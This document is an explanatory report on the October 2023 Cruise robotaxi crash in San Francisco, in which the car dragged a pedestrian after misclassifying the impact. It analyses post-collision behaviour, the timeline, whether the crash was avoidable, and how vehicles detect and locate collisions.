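# Post-Collision Vehicle Behavior as an Unanalyzed Hazard in Robotaxi Design

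## What must a driverless car do after a crash?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually with nobody at the wheel. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The engineering firm Exponent established the robotaxi's movements in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published with parts blacked out. The car's software had classified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic after that kind of collision.

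The car injured someone through its post-collision response, which is the set of actions it takes between first contact and the moment when people take charge of the vehicle or it resumes driving.

### The work after an impact

A human driver who feels a thump tries, without being told, to work out what the car hit, and decides whether to leave the car where it is or move it out of the way. The driver then gets out, looks around and under the car, helps anyone who is hurt, calls an ambulance, and waits until someone arrives. Exponent judged the robotaxi against this ordinary conduct. It concluded that an alert driver in the robotaxi's place would have known that some impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation."

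Very few of the tasks on that list involve driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together drive the vehicle in place of a person. Cruise had fitted its ADS to a Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary electric hatchback. The system could steer, brake and track what was on the road, but it could not get out of the car as a human driver can. A company that removes the driver has to assign the other tasks to someone or something else. In October 2023, those tasks fell partly to machines in the car and partly to people in several places.

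The car's sensors and onboard software had to detect and judge the impact. According to Exponent, Cruise's collision detection system compared several streams of data with a threshold and, once they crossed it, estimated the likelihood of injury from the type of object and the side of the car where contact occurred. The software used this judgment, called the impact classification, to select the next maneuver. A human driver can delay that decision while checking a mirror or opening the door, but the Cruise car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

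Remote assistants backed up the software. They can see a vehicle's data and advise or instruct it from a distance, but they do not drive it continuously. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes their usual work as guiding a car through situations beyond its design, so that the trip can continue and nobody has to drive out to free a stuck vehicle. Attending a crash is a rather different job. Cruise's assistants were contractors in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a reconstruction by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) explains that they had no remote steering wheel and did not supervise the driving, and stepped in only when a car requested help. On October 2 the car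 sent a request but did not wait for the answer, and the dragging was well under way before anyone in Arizona could have intervened.

Cruise's field contractors reached the scene 10 to 15 minutes after the crash. The city's emergency crews arrived sooner, within about eight minutes, because a bystander had called 911. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called 911, although the remote staff could tell from the video that the car had hit a pedestrian. The emergency crews then used a voice link in the car to ask the remote staff in Arizona to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has published recommendations for such interactions between rescuers and driverless cars (AVSC, 2024).

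The remaining item on the list is looking under the car, which is one of the easier ones for a human driver but had the weakest substitute in Cruise's division of labor. On October 2, no person looked under the car before it moved. The collision software relied on lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, and they had almost no view of a body so close to the bumper. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, and the ADS briefly detected them, but Exponent found that it never classified or tracked them.

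### The engineers' vocabulary

Most engineering terms for cars that cannot go on fit breakdowns better than crashes. Fallback, for example, is the change from normal driving to bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. The international definition, which Connected Automated Driving's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) reproduces, gives two triggers. Either the vehicle has left the conditions it was designed for, as when a robotaxi restricted to clear weather runs into a snowstorm, or a failure, such as the loss of a forward sensor, has impaired its driving. A collision is not in itself a trigger, because a car can hit someone within its intended conditions with every part working.

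Fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, or MRC. The standard definition comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines the field's terms. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats J3016's wording, which defines an MRC as a condition into which a user or the ADS may bring the vehicle after fallback "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip cannot or should not continue. The form an MRC takes depends on the situation. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once.

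Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition (MRC), despite its name, is only a stable, stopped condition and need not carry the lowest possible risk. SAE itself says that safety is outside J3016's scope. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, which after a collision means the risk of another one. It leaves out the risk to a person already lying against the wheels.

Where the car has to end up is also unsettled. Stanford CIS (2022), a law school research center, asked whether a stop in a live traffic lane can count as an MRC, and considered three cases. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car physically cannot reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best anyone could expect. The same is true if a blizzard blocks the road. In the third case, a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to see whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in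 the lane may be the best this ADS can now manage, but the rest of the car and the road would still have allowed something better. The center proposed calling the best stop the system can manage the "attainable" MRC, and the stop it should be held to the "expected" MRC. The expected MRC is outside the traffic lane unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. Without this distinction, the term MRC becomes circular, since whatever stop a system can achieve would count as success.

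That is a sensible minimum requirement for breakdowns, but applying it to the October 2 crash depends on whether the ADS has accurate information about its surroundings. A person under the car is a very good reason not to head for the curb. The expected MRC would have to allow for her, but the software had no usable record of where she was.

The terms are still changing. AVSC (2025) issued a taxonomy of stopped conditions in December 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a page from a regulation tracker, summarizes a draft amendment to United Nations vehicle rules that would in places replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

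A degraded state is a mode of reduced driving ability that the vehicle enters when it detects a failure in itself. Cruise ranked five of these states by what the car could still do, without regard to who was nearby. In the mildest, a car with a harmless fault could finish its shift; in the third, it would pull over and park; in the fifth, having lost its primary self-driving functions, it would stop quickly in its lane. The car that hit the pedestrian entered a degraded state only while dragging her, when one wheel's rotation fell out of step with the others. It stopped because the system had detected a problem with a wheel.

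Hazard analysis, done before a vehicle goes into service, is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. SAE International defines a hazard as a state of the system that may lead to injury or damage if outside conditions are bad enough. Its driving examples include leaving the roadway, losing traction and coming too close to a threatening object, all of which come before a collision. A car creeping forward with someone beneath it also fits the definition, but an analyst has to look past the moment of impact to find it.

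A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system that works as built. Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the October 2 crash. The pedestrian was mostly hidden from the lidar and the software had a poor estimate of her position, so it placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. Koopman treats the crash as a lesson in functional insufficiencies because looking only for broken parts would not have found this problem.

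A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts safety cases with a single pass mark that every vehicle must reach. For instance, an operator that claims its cars never drive off with a person underneath would have to support that claim with analysis and tests. The first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted on June 24, 2026, takes the safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

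### Staying in place and pulling over

A car that has just hit something and can still drive has two basic options. It can make an emergency stop, which means stopping in place and staying there, or a pullover maneuver to a stopping place out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month after the crash, describes both. In many cases the car would pull over and in others it would remain stationary, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent calls the version of the pullover that the car attempted on October 2 an "outermost lane stop".

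Pulling over after a crash can prevent a second one, because other drivers may hit a car standing in a live lane, perhaps at night and perhaps with passengers inside. A stopped car also blocks the street, and by the autumn of 2023 San Francisco's emergency responders had complained dozens of times about robotaxis in their way. Koopman's suggestion that this pressure may have led Cruise to have its cars pull over immediately is plausible but unproven. The only reason he found in the published analysis was the wish to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC).

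Staying in place reduces the risk that the car itself will injure someone further. A person may be under the car, against it, or caught on it, and moving even a few feet at walking pace can then do more damage than the original impact. A stationary car can still hurt someone. The Cruise car stopped with a rear tire on the woman's legs, but the rescuers still wanted it to stay where it was until they could get her out.

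Official advice had covered the first of these dangers for years. NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, includes behavior after a crash among its twelve safety elements. It asks companies to consider ways of returning the vehicle to a safe state immediately, such as cutting the power that drives the wheels and moving the vehicle off the roadway or to the safest place available. These two measures conflict, because a vehicle can't drive off the roadway once that power is cut. NHTSA tied the choice to the severity of the crash and gave no advice about checking for people around or beneath the car before moving it. In March 2025, seventeen months after the dragging, AVSC published a best practice for the moments just after a crash. It names both further injuries and secondary crashes among the harms that a vehicle's behavior can reduce (AVSC, 2025).

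A total ban on moving after a crash would be too strict. According to the summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposal on UN guidance specifies an exception for when a car has to move after a collision before anyone can verify that its ADS still works. A car stopped on a railway crossing would be an obvious example.

Both dangers are real, but the second is at issue here. Calling it "unanalyzed" implies that before Cruise put driverless cars into passenger service in San Francisco in September 2021, nobody had analyzed what would happen if a car moved with a person under or against it. That is a claim about Cruise's engineering, and it needs evidence. Cruise evidently foresaw that a car should stay put after some collisions, because it built a response for them. But it may still not have considered what would happen if the software chose the other response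 by mistake. There is little direct evidence either way. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems from its investigation.

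## What happened on October 2, 2023, second by second?

Almost every published timing of the crash comes from Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission together with a report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel. Cruise commissioned both. Exponent's engineers inspected the car, went through its recordings frame by frame and interviewed Cruise's staff. But they relied on data from Cruise and wrote that they could not guarantee it was accurate or complete. They also lacked time to evaluate every relevant part of the driving software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Cruise redacted even the number of cameras on the car, and describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants.

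Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise in the most favorable light. If so, the findings that hurt Cruise deserve more trust than those that help it. One finding that helps Cruise is Exponent's conclusion that no hardware failure or software fault contributed to the crash. That conclusion rests partly on Cruise's own maintenance records, a set of 19 work orders. The last is from the morning of the crash, when technicians cleaned the car's sensors and recalibrated its right front camera.

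The basic sequence has some outside support. In 2024, Cruise agreed to a short account of the events as part of settling a criminal charge of filing a false report about the crash. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, summarizes that account, which gives the same order of events and puts the dragging at more than 20 feet.

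### From the green light to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi was waiting at a red light at 5th and Market Streets, in the curb lane and without passengers, with the Nissan to its left. The light turned green and both cars pulled away. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds. She stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her off to the right.

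Exponent counts time from the moment the robotaxi's front bumper touched her. Koopman read the speeds in the first two rows off Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds from contact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
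| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | rising to 7.7 mph at most |
| 3.8 | Traction control registers wheel slip | moving |
| 5.8 | The ADS enters a degraded state | moving |
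| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest | 0 |

Accounts differ on how she went under the car. According to Exponent, she landed face down on the road before the bumper reached her. Koopman, relying on what a remote assistant saw, says she was at least partly on the robotaxi's hood first. If the car slowed evenly after contact, it traveled about 24 feet before its first stop. It then dragged her 20 feet.

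The software mistakenly chose an outermost lane stop, but the car was already in the outermost lane and need not have moved. A map error misplaced the lane's edge, so the ADS rejected the spot and drove on to find another. The car averaged about 2 mph over the next seven seconds.

The woman's trapped body brought the car to a stop. An image from 3.4 seconds after contact shows her leg around the left rear wheel, and at 3.8 seconds her body's resistance to the car's motion set off the traction control. By 5.8 seconds the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from that of the other wheels to trigger the degraded state. Luu's detailed published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report record that the software flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

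Exponent writes that this state triggered an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to stop. Koopman thinks "gradually slowing to a stop", another phrase in Cruise's scheme of degraded states, fits the timings better. Without the mismatch, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet.

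Nobody has published a medical account of how much the second movement added to her injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote that the movement "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries severely worse. That seems very likely, but he cites no medical evidence.

### Remote staff and rescuers

Within seconds of the crash, the car sent remote assistants in Arizona a three-second video clip, low in resolution but with sound. By Koopman's reading of the Quinn Emanuel report, they also had a connection to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. One assistant described the pedestrian being flung onto the hood and added, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". Both remarks come from notes that a Cruise interviewer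 took more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel could not check them because one assistant declined an interview and the other did not respond.

The evidence conflicts on when the remote connection opened. Luu's notes include a message that Cruise's chief operating officer sent the next morning, relaying a report that the car had moved one to two vehicle lengths before remote assistance connected. But an engineer who had examined the Arizona data had written a few hours earlier that the car drove forward during the first remote session, and Cruise told the DMV two weeks later that remote staff had been connected when the car moved. The second version has more evidence to support it. Even so, someone who connected at five seconds had less than four seconds to understand the scene and act before the car stopped by itself.

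Quinn Emanuel writes that remote assistance had classified the crash as a "minor collision", after which the car was designed to pull over. In Luu's transcription, the meeting note behind this claim reads only "Detected as a minor collision" and does not mention the remote staff. The software must have classified the crash, since the pullover began before any person could have contributed to it.

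The bystander's 911 call reached dispatchers at 9:31 p.m., two minutes after the impact. Video from the car shows people on the street looking underneath it and making phone calls. At 9:32 the car sent Arizona a longer, 14-second clip, which showed the collision but not the dragging. According to Luu's notes, emergency crews arrived between 9:33 and 9:38. At 9:37 they were talking to the remote staff through the car, and at 9:40 firefighters used heavy rescue tools to get the woman out.

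Cruise was slow to understand the crash. At 9:49 its incident team labeled the event "Sev-1", the category for minor collisions, and did not raise it to the top category until 11:31. Contractors who arrived at 10:17 could tell from evidence on the street that the car had moved after the impact. One of them took more than 100 photos and videos and found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. A Chevrolet Bolt is a little under 14 feet long, so this is farther than 20 feet, but the distance the car covered before its first stop would account for the difference.

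Cruise's staff nevertheless spent much of the night trying to correct news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer sent the first message telling a large group of them that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The engineer had worked this out from the data in Arizona.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Exponent concluded that the first impact "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman disputes much of Exponent's reasoning.

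Exponent's engineers calculated that the last moment at which a brake request could have prevented any contact, allowing for the delay in the brake system, was 0.78 seconds before the impact. The car was then traveling at 18.4 mph and was 21.5 feet from the point of contact.

The figure is plausible. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car needs a constant deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). With *v* at 8.23 meters per second and *d* at 6.55 meters, that is 5.2 meters per second squared, or about 0.53 g. The real requirement is higher because brakes take time to engage. The braking times that Exponent uses for human drivers imply a deceleration of about 0.7 g, at which the car would have needed about 16 feet to stop. The other 5 feet or so allow for a delay of about a fifth of a second, which is reasonable for a brake system.

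The pedestrian also landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact. A system that waited for her to land would have had to request braking with no time for processing. The ADS requested braking about half a second after she landed, which slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before it hit her. Exponent accepts that braking somewhat earlier could have made the impact less severe but did not estimate by how much. On the assumptions above, a request half a second before contact would have lowered the impact speed from 18.6 mph to roughly 13 mph.

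The ADS could have reacted before she landed. The Nissan hit her in the next lane 2.1 seconds before the last useful moment for braking, and one of the robotaxi's cameras recorded the collision. Exponent writes that the robotaxi might have hit her even if the ADS had reacted to that collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, which implies that a brake request at any point in those 2.1 seconds would have been early enough.

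Exponent's case about human drivers rests on reaction times. Drivers typically take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and at these speeds they need another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds is longer than the 2.9 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's. But adding the two times overstates the difficulty, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. If braking had to start at least 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's moment of contact, a driver who responded to the Nissan's impact within about 2.1 seconds could have stopped short of the pedestrian.

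That is near the fast end of Exponent's range, so most drivers would probably still have hit her, but at a lower speed. Glare or the pillar beside the windshield would have kept some from seeing the first impact. A driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane could not have responded in time, because responding to even an expected hazard takes at least 1.1 seconds and only 0.78 seconds were left.

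Koopman's objections start earlier, when the robotaxi sped up by about 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and "reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" necessary for the person's safety. In Koopman's view, this seems to require drivers to slow down whatever the traffic signal shows. But the words "or take any other action" allow for responses other than slowing down, and the robotaxi did move a little to the right in its lane after she had passed. The police cited both the pedestrian and the Nissan's driver, and considered the driver most at fault. Whatever the law requires, Koopman is right that a slower car would have had more time when she came back into its lane.

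Koopman also faults the software for not considering that other road users might hit each other. By 4.8 seconds before contact, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the ADS checked only whether either path would cross its own. After meeting with DMV officials, Cruise staff privately dismissed as an "insane hypothetical" the idea that the ADS should have braked for such a crash. Koopman answers that it is quite foreseeable for a vehicle to throw a pedestrian into another lane. The software could slow the car when a collision next to it looked likely, without having to predict where the pedestrian would land.

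According to Koopman, Exponent also shifts its standard of comparison. It treats the robotaxi as a highly proficient machine that can rely on its predictions when the car accelerates toward a pedestrian, but compares it with a human driver who could not have reacted that fast when the car brakes too late. The criticism is fair, particularly because the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people.

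Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting the time available to stop. If the count starts when the pedestrian lands in the lane, Exponent is right about human drivers and nearly right about the robotaxi. But if it starts with the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi had time to stop, and the case for calling the collision unavoidable is weak.

### What a driver would have done next

The comparison with a human driver mostly favors Cruise up to contact, but not after the first stop, because the attentive driver in Exponent's analysis would have investigated before driving on. Exponent gives no reaction times for this part of the crash, but the quickest human response among its earlier figures, 1.1 seconds, is more than twenty times as long as the robotaxi's pause between stopping and moving off. In that time, a driver would also have been considering the jolt of the front wheel going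 over the pedestrian.

The Nissan driver's actions don't excuse the dragging either. Quinn Emanuel stresses that the accident would never have occurred without the hit-and-run driver, which is true of the first impact, but Koopman points out that the driver had no part in starting the dragging. Exponent attributes the dragging to the misclassified impact and the map error. This finding is among the more trustworthy in the public record because Cruise paid for the analysis and had little to gain from that conclusion.

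## How does a robotaxi detect a collision and judge what it hit?

The robotaxi detected the collision, according to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, but its software then misidentified which part of the car had hit the pedestrian.

### Cruise's collision protocol

Exponent describes the protocol in a few pages with long passages blacked out, including the list of sensors that feed it. The legible parts give five steps:

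1. The system compares several streams of data with a threshold. If the data cross it, the system registers a potential collision.
2. It sorts whatever the car hit into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users (people outside vehicles) and small objects.
3. It assigns the impact to the front, rear, left side or right side of the car, based on where the software had placed nearby objects just before contact.
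4. It ranks the severity of the collision by how likely it is to have injured someone.
5. It selects a stopping maneuver.

Exponent calls the threshold "dynamic", and Cruise blacked out the details of how it varies. *Collision Detection for a Mobile Robot using Logistic Regression*, a study of small robots, describes an earlier, simple detector with a fixed threshold. That detector smooths a short run of accelerometer readings, measures how widely they scatter, and reports a collision when the scatter passes a set limit. On a car, potholes and hard braking would repeatedly trigger it, so the limit presumably has to rise and fall with the conditions.

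In Cruise's severity ranking, lower numbers meant a greater risk of injury, unlike in the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale on which higher numbers mean worse injuries. The tables for this part of the protocol are blacked out, so outsiders can't check which combinations of object and location led to which maneuver.

Exponent's findings show how the car was supposed to respond to two kinds of collision with a vulnerable road user. It was supposed to make an emergency stop if its front hit the person and, at least in circumstances like those of October 2, an outermost lane stop if its side did. Exponent describes the outermost lane stop as the response to a less severe collision.

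A plausible reason for the difference is that a car that brushes a cyclist with its door has probably left the cyclist beside it, with the road ahead clear, whereas someone struck by the front may be lying ahead of the car or under it. But a person who falls alongside a car can end up in front of its rear wheel. Nothing in the legible text indicates whether Cruise considered this possibility.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

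The ADS tracked the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan hit her. A track is the software's running estimate of an object's position and motion, which it corrects each time the sensors detect the object. When the detections stop, the software can only extrapolate from old data or drop the track.

Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the ADS's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent. The ADS last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. After that, it registered an unknown object that it could not track accurately and a patch of road ahead that it marked as occupied. It braked because of the occupied patch.

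By then she was face down and close to the bumper, and the lidar could detect only one leg, bent up and out toward the next lane. The collision detection system relied on a track that no longer matched her actual position and placed her beside the car.

An error of a foot or two could have been enough to turn a frontal impact into a side impact in the car's classification, because the left front wheel ran over the pedestrian and she was probably near the left end of the bumper. She had also just come from the left, so an outdated position would have placed her too far left. The unredacted part of the protocol lists four possible impact locations and has no category for an uncertain location. If Cruise's software did keep a measure of its own confidence, the company redacted that too.

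Exponent concludes that the failure to recognize a human being did not cause the car to drive on, and the protocol supports this view. Cruise treated every object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, including objects the software could not identify. The software therefore treated the unidentified object as it would have treated a pedestrian. Had it labeled the person correctly but misjudged their position in the same way, it would still have recorded a side impact and pulled over.

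Under the heading "Vanishing pedestrian", Koopman makes the broader complaint that the software tracked a person for more than half a minute, until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, and then behaved as though she had never been there. He thinks this recent history should have kept the car still until a remote assistant approved further movement. His complaint is compatible with Exponent's finding, which concerns only the label at the time of impact. Losing the track caused harm that the missing label alone did not, because the software lost both her position and the information that a person was nearby.

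Federal investigators at NHTSA used a similar framing in their inquiry into Cruise. They defined a "collision response incident" as one in which the system does not continuously detect and correctly classify a road user or object before, during and after a collision, and does not respond appropriately. Under that definition, classifying a person correctly at the moment of contact isn't enough if the system then loses track of them.

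The ADS received more evidence 1.6 seconds before the second movement began, when the left front wheel went over the pedestrian and triggered the anti-lock brakes. Wet leaves or a pothole can also trigger them, so the event was ambiguous on its own. But the system had just registered a collision, and it should have treated the two together as a sign that something might be under the car. The side camera also had her legs in view throughout. Koopman counts the camera images and the physical signs among the clues that the ADS failed to put together, and nothing in the legible parts of the protocol suggests that either could overrule the side-impact finding.

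### The error in the map

The wrong maneuver moved the car only because of an error in its semantic map, a stored map that labels features such as lanes and their edges. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane between it and the curb, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the ADS did not accept the stopping place.

By Exponent's account, the car probably would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had identified the impact correctly or if its map had been accurate. Exponent calls the mistaken finding of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. That seems right, since the map error mattered only because of where the car was. Even with a perfect map, a car that made the same mistaken finding in the left lane of that street would have had to cross a lane to reach its stopping place, with the pedestrian underneath.

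Koopman regards mapping errors as inevitable and says any such system has to tolerate them. Cruise apparently had similar priorities. In its recall report, it blamed the collision detection software and did not mention the map, and it updated that software as the remedy.

### How little a heavy car slows

One reason a company would use tracks to locate an impact is that hitting a person barely changes a car's motion.

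Suppose a car of mass *M* hits a stationary person of mass *m* at speed *v*, and the two then move together. Conservation of momentum gives the speed the car loses:

Δ*v* = *v* × *m* / (*M* + *m*)

If the robotaxi, a small electric car with self-driving equipment, has a mass of 1,800 kg and the person has a mass of 70 kg, the impact at 18.6 mph slows the car by 18.6 × 70 / 1,870, or about 0.7 mph. The contact can't slow the car much more than this unless the person bounces off ahead of it. If the wheel rides over someone who is already on the ground, the initial push may be smaller.

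An accelerometer measures how quickly the speed changes. A loss of 0.7 mph over a tenth of a second is a deceleration of roughly 0.3 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. If the contact lasts half as long, the deceleration doubles. Hitting a parked car of equal weight would slow the moving car by 9.3 mph, more than thirteen times the 0.7 mph loss.

The robotaxi was also braking. Exponent reported that its deceleration between contact and the first stop averaged 0.44 g and peaked at 1.17 g, and Koopman reads the graphs as showing that braking rose above 0.5 g only after contact. A 0.3 g bump would have occurred while the brakes were producing a similar deceleration. The software can allow for braking because it issued the command, but only as accurately as it can predict what the brakes, tires and road will do over the next tenth of a second.

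Steering also makes the direction of an impact harder to judge from the car's motion. A blow to the side pushes a car sideways and twists it, and a blow near one end of the bumper also twists it. The robotaxi had begun steering right a quarter of a second before the impact, and steering produces a sideways push and a twist too. Motion alone could still distinguish a frontal impact from a side impact, but with less certainty.

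In the same example, the collision absorbs about 2,300 joules, which is low for a car crash, though such a collision can kill a pedestrian. Designers of contact detectors might draw the line between low-energy and high-energy collisions at, say, 5,000 joules, so this one would count as low-energy.

Airbag systems therefore don't detect every collision. *Low Impact Detection for Automated Driving Vehicles* (Kanzler, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022), a patent application by the German parts supplier ZF, points out that a car can hit a pedestrian, an animal or another vehicle too lightly for its safety system to recognize a crash. A human driver would stop and check, and could be committing a crime by driving away. An automated car needs another way to detect these impacts.

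### What each sensor can tell

The force on the car in the example averages about 5,600 newtons, roughly the weight of a 570 kg object. It seems faint only because it acts on an 1,800 kg car. A plastic bumper cover weighs a few kilograms, so the same blow shakes it much harder. This is the main argument for putting sensors in or just behind the car's outer panels.

| Method | What it can tell | What it can miss or confuse |
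|---|---|---|
| Accelerometers on the frame | That the whole car has lurched, and roughly in which direction | Soft or glancing contact; a person, a pothole and the brakes can look alike |
| Pressure tube behind the bumper | That something has squeezed the bumper, and how hard | Contact with any part of the car that has no tube |
| Microphones on the body | A thud or scrape, and its approximate place | Quiet contact; slammed doors and other loud noises nearby |
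| Contact strips | That a panel has bent at a known spot | Contact that misses the strip or does not bend the panel |
| Cameras | What an object is, sometimes from a small visible part | Whether something very close has actually touched the car; detail in darkness or glare |
| Lidar | The position and shape of whatever it can see | Anything hidden by the car's own body |
| Underbody sensors | That something is touching or moving beneath the floor | What it is; road debris and spray may set them off |

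Lidar measures position very well, but its view is worst right next to the car, which limits its use for locating an impact. Cruise redacted its sensor layout, so this example uses a hypothetical car with one lidar in the middle of its roof. The roof is 1.6 meters high, its edge is 0.9 meters from the sensor, and the sensor stands 0.3 meters above it. By similar triangles, the roof hides the ground out to 1.6 × 0.9 / 0.3, or 4.8 meters from the side of the car.

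The lidar can see tall objects much closer to the car. A standing adult's head stays visible right up to the door. A person lying down rises perhaps 0.3 meters from the road and is out of view within about 3.9 meters. Someone who falls next to this car is therefore hidden from the lidar, except for whatever sticks up, such as a raised leg.

Real robotaxis carry several lidars, and mounting some of them lower and nearer the corners greatly shrinks the hidden area. However, no sensor on the outside of the bodywork can see far under the floor, and the last few inches around the car remain difficult to sense. According to *System to detect impacts* (2023), a patent filed in 2020, even a car with multiple overlapping cameras, radars and lidars may be unable to tell an impact from a near miss when the object is very close, in some places less than an inch away.

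The patent gives the example of a cyclist who rolls into the back of a stopped car at under 1 mph. The sensors track the cyclist until the last few inches, and the bump is too soft for the motion sensors to detect, so the patent adds microphones. Once the perception software predicts a possible contact, the system checks a short window of audio, perhaps 10 to 30 milliseconds, for a spike. Vibration travels faster through the car's body than sound does through the air, and comparing arrival times at several microphones helps locate the impact. A trained classifier then tries to distinguish a bicycle hitting the car from a door slamming.

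Volvo has patented a way to detect light collisions that needs no microphones. The method in *Low-impact collision detection* (2023), the granted version of an application by Albinsson, Angelis and Yang (2021), compares the car's acceleration with readings from level sensors, which measure the position of the body relative to each wheel. This should help distinguish collisions from potholes and speed bumps, because a jolt from the road moves the wheels relative to the body and a blow to a door mostly does not. The method might do badly with a person under a wheel, who would lift that wheel much as a speed bump does.

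Little published work covers sensing beneath the car. *Patent classifications*, a database listing, includes an invention that mounts an accelerometer on a metal panel under a vehicle to pick up the sound of a crash. The airbags deploy only when both the sound and the impact sensors indicate a crash. The system would not necessarily detect a person, although a body scraping along the panel would presumably make it vibrate.

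### Prediction first, contact second

Several of these designs use the cameras and lidar first, then the contact sensors only for confirmation. In ZF's version, the cameras identify the part of the car at risk, and the airbag controller then reads whichever accelerometers, pressure sensors or microphones best cover that part. The controller can also check whether the car has twisted as it would from a blow there.

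A Cruise patent filed in June 2022, "Collision detection system for autonomous vehicle", follows the same order. Patent Leaderboard's *Shreyans Kushwaha*, a list of one inventor's patents, includes the title, and Justia's *Patents Assigned to GM* reproduces the abstract. The system receives a prediction that the car will hit something, then looks for confirmation in data from one onboard sensor. If it finds none, it tries a second. It then determines the severity from the prediction and the confirming data, and prompts an action to match.

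This arrangement reduces false alarms, because the system ignores a jolt from a slammed door unless it has also predicted a collision. However, the confirmation can leave an error in the prediction uncorrected. A jolt confirms that the car has hit something, but may reveal little about whether the object was in front of the car or beside it. Something similar happened on October 2, though a patent does not show what Cruise had installed. In Koopman's timeline, the robotaxi's "collision checker" predicted an imminent collision 0.41 seconds before contact. The prediction was correct and the system registered the impact, but it identified the wrong location.

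Cruise had also considered measuring the location of an impact directly. GM Cruise Holdings' *Vehicle Surface Impact Detection* (2022), a patent application published almost seventeen months before the crash, describes continuously monitored accelerometers, microphones or similar sensors behind the bumper covers and door panels. The sensor nearest the impact registers the largest disturbance, and those farther away register a smaller one slightly later, so the software can work out where the impact occurred without lidar data. A separate motion sensor on the frame helps the software discount shaking from the road and the drivetrain.

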